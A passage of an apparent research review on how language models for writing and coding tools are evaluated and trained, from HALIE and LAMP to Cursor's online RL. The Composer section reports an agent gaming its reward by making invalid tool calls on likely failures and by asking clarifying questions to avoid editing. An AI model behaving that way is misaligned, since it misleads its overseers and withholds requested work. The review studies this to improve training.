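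Lee and colleagues organised these differences into a framework called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation). An evaluation can look at the output or the whole process, take the view of an outsider or the user, and measure quality or preference. That makes eight combinations, and standard benchmarks cover only one, an outsider's judgement of an output's quality. Preference comparisons by raters add, at most, an outsider's preference between outputs, which leaves six combinations uncovered. Measuring those six wouldn't be enough to produce a reward, because reinforcement learning needs a single number and someone would have to decide how to weigh, for example, a user's sense of ownership against time saved.

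### Whether the best model is the best assistant

The same researchers tested whether models that score well without a user involved also serve users best. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which Mechanical Turk workers chatted about social situations, answered quiz questions, solved crosswords, edited summaries or wrote metaphors. Each session used one of four models. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Davinci was GPT-3 without that tuning, and Jumbo came from AI21 Labs.

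On the quiz, people using TextDavinci answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 48% to 54% for the other models. Models that were more accurate on their own usually had more accurate users, but not in every subject. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate model on its own, yet its users tied for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate model on its own and Jumbo the least, but Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's. Each subject had only six questions, so these reversals are weak evidence.

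The summaries give a clearer example. Outside evaluators judged the models' original summaries of news articles, while users edited them and rated the help they got:

| Model | Summaries consistent with the article (outside evaluators) | Average edit distance in words | Helpfulness out of 5 (users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65% | 12.4 | 4.2 |
| TextBabbage | 89% | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Davinci | 57% | 14.2 | 3.8 |
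| Jumbo | 56% | 15.1 | 3.3 |

TextBabbage scored highest for consistency but needed the most editing. It copied much longer passages from the articles than the other models, which keeps a summary accurate but may leave the user with more to rewrite. The system added each user's edited summaries to the next prompt. Over ten summaries, people using TextDavinci had to edit progressively less, while people using TextBabbage had to edit more.

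Users' opinions can be misleading too. Crossword solvers rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one. On another puzzle, users of both instruction-tuned models did worse than users of the other models. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook fluent, confident errors for help. For instance, TextBabbage generated the false claim that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup in response to a user. So replacing raters with users would not stop judges from rewarding persuasive mistakes.

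Instruction tuning may also have made the models' output less varied. When a user said "I have a cat", all five of TextDavinci's sampled replies asked for the cat's name. Davinci's replies were more varied, though one, "This sentence is false", had nothing to do with the cat. In the metaphor task, users accepted 71% of Davinci's suggestions and 51% of TextDavinci's, and they finished a sentence faster with Davinci. They rated the two about equally helpful, but only 32 people took part in that task, and the differences in their ratings weren't statistically significant.

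HALIE is good evidence that outside ratings and usefulness can differ, but weaker evidence that they usually do. It compares models with and without instruction tuning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences. The workers were also paid to do assigned tasks, whereas ordinary users choose their own.

### What writers accept and keep

The *CoAuthor* dataset is an example of feedback collected inside a writing tool. Sixty-three writers produced 830 stories and 615 essays in a text editor connected to GPT-3. When a writer pressed tab, five suggestions appeared, and the writer could add one to the text or ignore them all. The editor recorded every insertion, deletion, cursor movement and choice, with the time of each.

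An average session lasted 11 minutes and produced 418 words. The writer asked for suggestions about 12 times, accepted one 72% of the time, and wrote 73% of the final text. The acceptance rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the instructions required writers to collaborate with the system.

Acceptance is also a crude measure of a suggestion's value. One writer accepted a sentence but had to correct "emminent" to "imminent", while another wanted a name for a stereotypical rich athlete and was delighted with GPT-3's suggestion, "Chadwick". Each counts as one acceptance. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, such as that of a person or place, and writers used 20% of those names again later. Lee and colleagues point out that even a dismissed suggestion can inspire a writer, yet it would count as a failure if suggestions were judged only by acceptance.

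Edits carry more information, but they need interpretation. Fang and colleagues used the *CoAuthor* logs to test a measure that gives more weight to correcting facts or meaning than to changing surface wording. Its correlation with the time writers spent editing was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary edit distance. Heavy editing doesn't always mean the writer disliked a suggestion, because the suggestion may have given them a better idea.

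Rewarding accepted suggestions could even work against what writers want. Writers who wrote a larger share of the text themselves felt more ownership of it (a correlation of 0.3), while their satisfaction was almost unrelated to that share. A policy that learned to maximise accepted words would reduce the writer's share. These are only correlations, however, and writers who already felt less attached to a piece may have asked for more help.

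Writers also wanted different things from the tool. In a survey question that allowed several answers, 63% of story writers said they used it to advance the plot and 51% to add detail. Some collaborated more when the suggestions were random and surprising, and others when they were predictable. A single reward model trained on which suggestions all the writers accepted would average over these differences.

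### Why so few people have trained on it

Collecting choices can be inexpensive. *CoAuthor* paid $2.50 a session, or about $3,600 for all 1,445 sessions, which contain some 17,000 requests for suggestions. But a training run needs far more reactions. *CoAuthor*'s writers asked for suggestions about once a minute. At that rate, getting a human reaction to each of the 256,000 responses in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run would take roughly 4,000 hours of writing.

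A reward model could substitute for the writers, but it would have to predict what a particular writer would do with a suggestion at a particular point in a document, which is much harder than predicting raters' preferences.

Testing the result also takes a lot of time. Raters can compare two responses in minutes, whereas Amar and colleagues needed about 30 hours of participants' writing time for a single comparison of two versions of an assistant. In HALIE, each summarisation session took 30 minutes, so having every worker try all four models would have taken two hours per person. The researchers instead gave different models to different people, which makes it harder to separate a model's effect from individual differences. They also had to leave out some models that were far too slow for live use.

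Many researchers who study writers also can't train the models those writers use. *CoAuthor* used GPT-3 without retraining it and changed only the settings that control randomness. HALIE treated each model as a black box that turns a prompt into text. Companies can train their models and watch how customers use them, but a useful log may contain every sentence a writer typed and then deleted. The 2024 review lists privacy among users' concerns, including the feeling that a system is watching them write. Privacy is a good reason not to publish such logs, but without them academics are left with small studies of paid volunteers.

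Academic specialisation makes this worse. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers in language processing focus on model performance, while those in human–computer interaction focus on how people use a system. Training on interactions requires both kinds of expertise.

### Better tools without new training

CoWriter improved the experience of writing without changing the model. Amar and colleagues gave 14 graduate students two assistants, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same chat window, document and sources. The ordinary assistant followed requests. CoWriter had instructions to lead the writer through setting a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting and revising, and to keep asking for the writer's own ideas. A second component tracked progress, and a third reviewed the draft without seeing the conversation. Each student wrote a blog post of 750 to 1,000 words with each assistant.

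Eleven students found CoWriter more engaging than the ordinary assistant, and two found it less engaging. Eleven were more willing to publish the CoWriter post under their own name, and one was more willing to publish the other post. Nine found CoWriter less mentally demanding, and three found it more demanding. Outside readers also tended to prefer the CoWriter posts for their language and for how interesting they were.

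The study changed several things at once, including how precisely the assistant cited its sources, so we can't tell which changes helped. The students could also tell the assistants apart, and a tool that constantly asks questions may suit a guided exercise better than an urgent report. Still, the result suggests that when a writing tool disappoints, the cause may be partly its instructions and interface, not only its training.

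MindCopilot's user study points the same way. Thirty people wrote with four versions of an assistant, all based on GPT-5.1:

| Version | Window switches | Minutes of editing | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for requests | 15.8 | 46.4 | not applicable |
| Volunteers suggestions based on the nearby text | 8.5 | 32.9 | 18.6% |
| Also uses the writer's earlier reactions | 8.9 | 31.1 | 21.6% |
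| Also decides when and how to suggest | 8.2 | 31.3 | 27.9% |

The last version had the highest acceptance rate but saved no more time than the one before it. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by withholding low-confidence suggestions, so developers need to measure the time saved as well. Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret without a description of the interface. These rates are far below the 72% in *CoAuthor*, where writers had asked for help and could choose from five options.

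Fang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reinforcement learning, using acceptance by a simulated writer as the only reward. The simulated writer, which they built, is a language model that puts each suggestion through a series of checks, from grammar to style and meaning, and rejects it at the first failure. Acceptance rose from 1.5% to 8.3%. It reached 9.7% when the model was also given earlier reactions, both in training and in the test. GPT-5.1, without this training, scored 17.6% and 19.6% in the same two settings.

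This shows that a model can learn from simulated acceptance, but the reward and the test were the same measure, and no person used the trained model. The simulated writer is also a rough copy of a real one. Its best version agreed with experts on 82% of decisions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.25. And because the simulation starts from finished articles, what should come next is already fixed, so it would probably have rejected "Chadwick".

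### How far the claim still holds in 2026

The claim that writing and interactive tools are underexplored is partly out of date when applied to testing, because researchers now have public logs, measures of editing effort and several controlled studies with users. Lee and colleagues speculated that the popularity of chat had led developers to optimise for interaction, narrowing the gap between a model's scores and its usefulness, but they didn't test this on newer models.

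Learning from accepted or edited text can no longer fairly be called underexplored either. Researchers have trained models on professional writers' edits, and the company behind the code editor Cursor has trained a model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

The word "underexplored" still fits benefits that take a whole session or longer to appear, such as feeling that a text is one's own or becoming a better writer. The CoWriter study measured the feeling of ownership after each session but didn't use it for training. Improvement as a writer might take months to show, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model that should be rewarded for it.

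## Training models to write better prose

No program can check whether a paragraph is well written, and skilled readers disagree about it. In an experiment in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), three professional writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. They overlapped on only about 57% of the text they marked, and often gave different reasons for changing the same phrase.

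Preference comparisons may also fail to penalize stock phrases. Suppose two drafts of a story both contain the phrase "a sense of unease". The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the drafts' scores, so anything they share cancels out, and the reward model can't learn from the rater's choice that the phrase is stale. It could learn this from a pair in which only one draft used the phrase, but such pairs may be scarce, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found the same stock phrases in the output of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

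### Comparing texts without errors

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can recognise good writing when there are no mistakes to find. They prepared prompts for 51 kinds of text in English and Chinese, from poems to apology letters, and had 20 language models answer each prompt five times. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. The benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, includes a pair of answers only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least a point. This produced 1,800 pairs.

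Four standard reward models, which output a single score, chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and guessing would give 50%. The paper contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a verdict, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and two other generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so the three average about 65%. Writing out reasons doesn't seem to be enough on its own to improve accuracy, because judges with extended reasoning did no better than judges without it.

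The benchmark has some flaws. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. One of the four standard reward models was built for mathematics, and its English scores are identical to those of a much larger general model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the other standard models did poorly enough to suggest that much of what reward models usually learn is how to spot errors.

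### Pairs made from experts' edits

A rater can edit one draft instead of choosing between two. The edited version becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one, so they differ only where the rater changed something. Chakrabarty and colleagues used this method to build the LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished) corpus.

They began with published paragraphs, mostly from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. Three language models each answered about a third of the instructions, with orders to avoid clichés and ornamental language. In a pilot study, eight writers marked whatever bothered them in 200 of the responses and described the problems in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers with graduate training in creative writing then edited 1,057 paragraphs,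 making 8,035 edits and assigning each to a category:

| Category | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | 28% | "seemed to hover" becomes "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | one long sentence about a drunk friend becomes several short ones |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | a "concrete behemoth" casting shadows over a "desolate landscape" simply "cast a long shadow" |
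| Cliché | 17% | a feeling "like a heavy blanket" becomes "Her mother would never come back" |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, inconsistent tense | 17% together | "a residue of weary resilience" becomes "She cried without relief" |

One of the paragraphs describes someone waiting in a car for a phone call during a storm in La Conchita, California. The model had written that the rain intensified, "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The writer ended that sentence at "The rain intensified", broke up a long sentence about flooded streets, skidding cars and running people, and made a trailing phrase about a woman's eyes "darting" a separate sentence. Writers scored every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing, and the researchers adjusted the scores for how generous each writer was. This paragraph's score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

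Twelve of the writers later ranked three versions of 200 other paragraphs: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited automatically. They didn't know which was which, and none of them saw a paragraph they had edited. Across 600 rankings, the writer-edited version came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60% of the time. The automatically edited version usually ranked in between. Agreement among the writers was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

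This is good evidence that the edits improved the paragraphs by the standards of writers like these, but weaker evidence about readers in general, since all the judges had trained on the same seven categories.

The automatic editor was a language model prompted with examples of the writers' edits. It did equally well whether it found the weak phrases itself or a writer had already marked them, so rewriting was the harder step. It could put ornate sentences into plain language, but it rarely managed to add the specific details that a vague paragraph lacked.

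### A reward model for writing quality

A second paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), used the edits to train Writing Quality Reward Models. The best one is a small text classifier based on ModernBERT, trained jointly to pick the better of two paragraphs and to predict the writer's score for a single paragraph. The La Conchita paragraph would provide four training examples: the original and edited versions as a pair in each order, the original with its score of 3.3, and the edited version with its score of 7.0. A thousand pairs gave 4,000 examples.

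The second paper lists 1,282 pairs in LAMP, not 1,057. Three writers had each edited the same 50 of the original paragraphs, but counting each of those paragraphs as three pairs brings the total to only 1,157. The corpus probably grew between the two papers.

The trained model scored 74.3% on a benchmark that combines five sets of paired texts. A general reward model, Skywork-Reward, scored 60.5% on it, despite scoring 93% on the original RewardBench. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, worse than guessing, mainly because it chose writing by language models over writing by people.

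The 74.3% needs some unpacking, because it is the average of five very different results:

| Set of pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Published authors against model imitations | 1,120 | 99.8% |
| *New Yorker* stories and model versions | 144 | 80.6% |
| Test paragraphs from LAMP | 1,206 | 72.6% |
| Published authors against student imitations | 300 | 67.3% |
| Chatbot Arena votes on creative writing | 1,959 | 51.0% |

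In the first set, the researchers assumed that the published author's version was better, without having anyone judge the pairs. A commercial detector of AI-generated text, which isn't designed to judge quality, scored 100% on the same pairs, so the reward model may have succeeded there by recognising machine prose. Without that set, its average falls to about 68%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the reward model on new writing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the full record of the LAMP edits, so that each model learned to list the weak phrases in a draft, propose replacements and apply them. For each of 100 drafts, a fine-tuned model wrote 20 edited versions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the chosen version and a random edit. The chosen version had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and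 2.26 for the draft.

The reward model's scores matched the writers' preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point, so a developer can ignore small differences. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the reward model had been trained only on paragraphs with all the edits or none.

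The model doesn't transfer well to longer work. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) tested it on 1,133 sets of four stories, asking it to pick the best story in each set. It was right 24.0% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. It had learned from paragraphs of at most a few hundred words, which are too short to show whether a plot holds together or an ending works.

Xia and colleagues trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs of stories. About 6,000 pairs were based on readers' engagement with published stories. For another 30,000, a language model made a human-written story worse in a controlled way, for example by giving it a weaker ending. For a further 10,000, language models wrote both continuations of a story, but only the model that wrote the preferred one had access to the human author's continuation. For most of the remaining pairs, a language model chose the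 preferred story.

The better of the two models scored 75.0% on the paper's benchmark, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. Four language models had ranked most of the benchmark's stories before people checked the results, so those models' preferences probably influenced the answer key. In a separate test, human annotators alone ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. The new reward models picked a lower-ranked story than competing models did in fewer than 30% of cases.

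### Reinforcement learning on stories and essays

Flaws in a reward model can do limited harm when it only chooses among finished drafts, but much more when it is used for reinforcement learning. Several teams tried reinforcement learning on creative writing in 2026.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started with more than 4,000 pairs of story passages judged by professional screenwriters. The screenwriters had recorded only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that matched the screenwriter's choice regardless of which passage came first, and used them to teach a generative reward model to explain its judgements. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, plus synthetic pairs on which several language models agreed. On 500 new pairs, the 32-billion-parameter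 version agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size.

The new reward model compares two stories, but GRPO needs a reward for each story, so the researchers picked one story from each group at random as a reference. They gave stories +1 for beating the reference and −1 for losing to it. They used this reward to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text.

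*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash in place of a trained reward model. Gemini scores each story on six strengths, such as character and pacing, and ten faults, such as predictability and over-explanation. The researchers added overwrought language to the list of faults because models optimised for the strengths started writing purple prose.

POLARIS also adds a published human story to each group of five stories from the policy. It calculates the human story's advantage as GRPO does, but uses the average and standard deviation of only the policy's stories. It then multiplies the result by a weight that rises to 0.4 early in training. For example, if the policy's stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a human story that scores 0.60 is four standard deviations above the average, so its advantage at full weight is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. This gives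 the policy a better story to learn from even when its own stories all get similar scores.

The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 1,388 prompts and stories for just under $500. GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training, scored the results using the same criteria. The average score rose from 18.5 to 52.1. Ordinary GRPO, without the human stories, reached 49.7, so most of the gain came from the judge's rewards. The human stories helped more on requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, where they raised the score from 37.7 to 44.1. SFT on the same stories did much worse, with an average score of −60.6.

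In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the reasoning that comes before the final text. They noticed that reasoning models plan their writing but rarely check or revise it. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a broad test of writing tasks, only from 71.2 to 71.8. They had one model write drafts and another criticise them, then turned the criticism and revisions into examples of a writer thinking aloud. In the reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each final answer with a good reference. It also rewarded reflections that found a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text.

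SFT on these examples raised the WritingBench score to 80.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.8, so three quarters of the total gain came from the examples. Reinforcement learning alone reached 78.4.

Other projects turn the judge's taste into a rubric. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes distilling an expert evaluator's critiques and scores of 1,000-word stories into instructions for a weaker grader. The two graders' scores can differ as long as they agree on how far each story is above or below the others in its group, because that determines the update.

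*Writer-R1* (2026) uses the share of available rubric points as its reward and gives a response 0.4 by default if scoring fails. The default keeps a training run going, but it also means that a response that makes scoring fail can get a higher reward than one that is scored normally and gets 30% of the points. If the policy produced such failures often enough, training could reinforce them.

### Whether human readers agreed

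Li and colleagues and Rajendhran and colleagues had people compare the trained models' writing with that of other models. The table counts ties as half a win:

| Trained model | Opponent | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' story model | The same model after SFT only | 77% |
| Li and colleagues' story model | Reinforcement learning with a standard reward model | 73% |
| Li and colleagues' story model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% |
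| POLARIS, 9 billion parameters | The same model before training | 67.5% |
| POLARIS, 9 billion parameters | Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters | 51% |

The results from Li and colleagues are the stronger evidence, because evaluators compared stories for 300 new prompts. Li and colleagues also tested the generative reward model more directly by replacing it with the standard reward model and keeping the rest of the training method the same. Evaluators preferred stories from the version trained with the generative reward model 62.7% of the time. The win over Gemini is harder to interpret, because the policy had extra training on stories before reinforcement learning and had the narrow task of continuing a story from an outline and character profiles.

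For POLARIS, two people rated 60 pieces without knowing which model wrote them. Their ratings confirmed the improvement over the original model, though the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 55% to 80%. They did not confirm that POLARIS had overtaken the larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. POLARIS's win rate against Qwen was 51% in the human ratings, with an interval of 41% to 61%. The automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used a different set of prompts and gave POLARIS a lead of 134 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68%.

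One possible reason for the gap is that the automatic judges give points for a distinctive voice even when a story is confusing. The raters liked the stories' voice and atmosphere but complained of heavy jargon, contradictory details and confusing transitions. One story about a hacker on a date describes a handshake in terms of packet loss, and a rater called the story interesting but logically incoherent. The automatic judges also rated GPT-5.4's stories above the published human ones, which is a reason to distrust their scores near the top of the scale.

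A model judge scored R2-Write's outputs on WritingBench. The gains show that the policy got better at meeting written criteria, but they don't show whether human readers prefer its essays.

### Loss of variety

A model's paragraphs can get better individually while becoming more alike. For example, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the LAMP paragraphs but almost never in the published paragraphs the instructions were based on. The models also overused sentence patterns such as "a mix of pride and" and "a flicker of hope or". Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the three models share phrases because their developers used overlapping training data, or because one model was trained on another's output.

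That comparison is between people and finished chat models, so we can't tell from it how much of the sameness comes from preference training. Comparisons with untuned models are more informative. In one HALIE example, an instruction-tuned model's replies to a user varied less than the untuned GPT-3's. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, which found that people's essays became more alike when they wrote with InstructGPT but not with the original GPT-3. InstructGPT was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data either.

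Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on whatever scores highest, so it would reduce variety even with a perfect reward model. Another proposed cause is that raters favour familiar text, whatever its quality. Suppose the reward is a response's quality $q$ plus a small bonus for being likely under the reference model:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

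$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes three equally good story openings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α is 0.1, raters would prefer the most common opening to the rarest only 52% of the time. Few people would notice this bias in the data. Yet the optimal policy would use the most common opening 66% of the time at β = 0.1, and 95% of the time at β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it still shifts the model toward the most common opening.

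Raters' preference for familiar text probably depends on who they are. About 17% of the LAMP writers' edits removed clichés, so these writers showed little preference for familiar phrasing. The reward model trained on their edits agreed with Chatbot Arena voters only 51% of the time. This suggests that crowds and trained writers may want different things, although Arena votes also reflect whether an answer did what the voter asked.

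The simplest remedy is to ask the model for several responses at once instead of sampling them separately. Zhang and colleagues got a wider range of values this way when they collected the Community Alignment dataset. The method needs no training, but someone still has to choose among the responses.

Other remedies change the training. Rajendhran and colleagues cite DivPO, which adds variety to the preference-training objective, and DPWriter, which encourages varied plans during reinforcement learning. Their own method includes human-written stories in every group, but they tested it for quality and length. Better scores on those measures don't imply that the policy's stories differ more from one another.

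Experts' edits could also help, because writers fix the same problem in different ways. Three of the LAMP writers objected to a clause about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers "barreling over one another", and the third deleted the clause. Training a policy to imitate all three edits would expose it to three ways to fix the cliché. A policy trained hard on a reward model's scores for those versions would learn to always use the highest-scoring one.

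## Learning from the users of interactive tools

Researchers paid the LAMP writers to edit paragraphs, but people who use a writing or coding tool edit its output because they need it for their own work. They also accept suggestions, ignore them, complain and ask again. A company can collect these reactions cheaply, and they come from the people the tool is meant to help. But the reactions are harder to interpret than a rater's choice between two responses, because most users weren't trying to judge anything.

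### What each reaction reveals

| Signal | What it reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | It looked useful at that moment | The user may delete it a minute later |
| Editing the output | What the user changed and what they wanted instead | The user may have had a new idea, or may have overlooked an error |
| A follow-up message | Often, why the answer fell short | Most messages contain no clear judgement, and a complaint can be mistaken |
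| A thumbs-up or other rating | Whether the user liked the answer | The user may not know the consequences yet |
| Completing the task | Whether the tool reached a defined goal | The check may reject a good result or ignore what the user cares about |

Developers can train a model on a user's edit in several ways, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) explains. Suppose a parent cuts an assistant's paragraph about the moon landing down to two sentences. A developer can train the model to imitate the two sentences, treat them as the preferred response and the paragraph as the rejected one, or treat the number of changes as a penalty to reduce. The model doesn't learn what was wrong with the paragraph from imitation, or what the parent wrote instead from the penalty.

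Estimates of how often users give feedback in conversation depend on what counts as feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 36% of messages, excluding each conversation's opening request, refined or corrected an earlier one. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label a cleaned English part of the same collection and found criticism in 14.2% of follow-ups. Much of the difference probably comes from messages like "Could you provide more details?", which suggest that the answer was poor without complaining. Praise was below 2% in both analyses, so its absence doesn't mean the user was unhappy.

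Even a task with a definite outcome can be hard to score. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, served by a GPT-5.2 agent. An automatic check compared the company's final database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can be wrong about whether a refund went through, but the check has known faults too, and it can't distinguish a finished task from a correct refusal.

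### Cursor's code completion

Cursor's code editor has a model, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains this model on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions, using a system that handles over 400 million requests a day.

The reward has to discourage bad interruptions as well as encourage good suggestions. If the model were rewarded for accepted suggestions but not penalized for rejected ones, it would learn to suggest something at every keystroke. If the reward were the acceptance rate, it would learn to make only obvious suggestions, such as a closing bracket.

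Suppose an accepted suggestion earns $a$, a rejected one costs $c$, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$ap - c(1-p) = (a+c)\,p - c$$

This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{a+c}$$

Cursor's example uses a reward of $a = 0.75$ for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of $c = 0.25$ for a rejected one, so the threshold is 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. Doubling both values leaves the threshold unchanged, while making them equal would raise it to 50%. The model doesn't have to output $p$, because training makes it more likely to suggest in situations where suggestions have been rewarded. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further ones.

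GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, handled the problem with a separate filter. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain cite, the filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the model itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

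To keep the data fresh, Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next update. This cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours.

The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but with fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. That is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the accepted code got better.

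### A coding agent updated every five hours

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it if the results are good.

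Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small, and Cursor published no margins of error. Still, whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better measure than whether the user accepted it, because problems have some time to appear.

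Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the agent was editing less often and changed the reward. A zero reward for doing nothing works well for Tab, where making no suggestion is often the right choice, but a similar reward lets an agent avoid the work people have asked it to do.

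Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to cheat undetected when real users supply the reward, because people with work to finish notice when the tool fails them. This is true when an agent stops editing, but the argument is less convincing for hidden bugs. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment often accepted incorrect programs even after running their own tests. Composer also usually receives its feedback within an hour of an edit, and many bugs take longer to appear.

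Longer tasks are also harder to learn from, because a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which step went wrong. When Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, it added written feedback on particular points in a session.

### Follow-up messages as training data

In a conversation, users often explain what they wanted. Jin and colleagues turn these explanations into preference pairs. For example, when a user asks for statistics, the model rewrites its previous answer to include them. The researchers then use DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original.

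Many requests get no useful follow-up. For these, the researchers score 64 answers with a reward model that also takes a summary of the user's past conversations as input, then pair the best answer with the worst.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods. OpenAI's o3 then judged, from each user's point of view, whether the new answers were better than ChatGPT's original ones:

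| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Best and worst of 64, general reward | 47.9% |
| Best and worst of 64, reward based on the user's history | 51.3% |

Feedback helped, but having the model try again without it produced about 70% of the gain from rewriting. The rewrites improved results by about 23 points when a reward model filtered out bad pairs, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama's 73% to 74% of the time.

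The feedback may be noisy partly because the users had been talking to ChatGPT, whose answers the researchers replaced with Llama's before training. Some complaints may therefore refer to faults that the new answers don't have. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Having a strong model rewrite answers using feedback wasn't necessarily better than having it write new ones, and training on the feedback improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

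Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the rewriting and the reward model. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write the same answer if it had seen the user's next message first. For token $y_i$ in an answer to prompt $x$, with follow-up $o$, the advantage is

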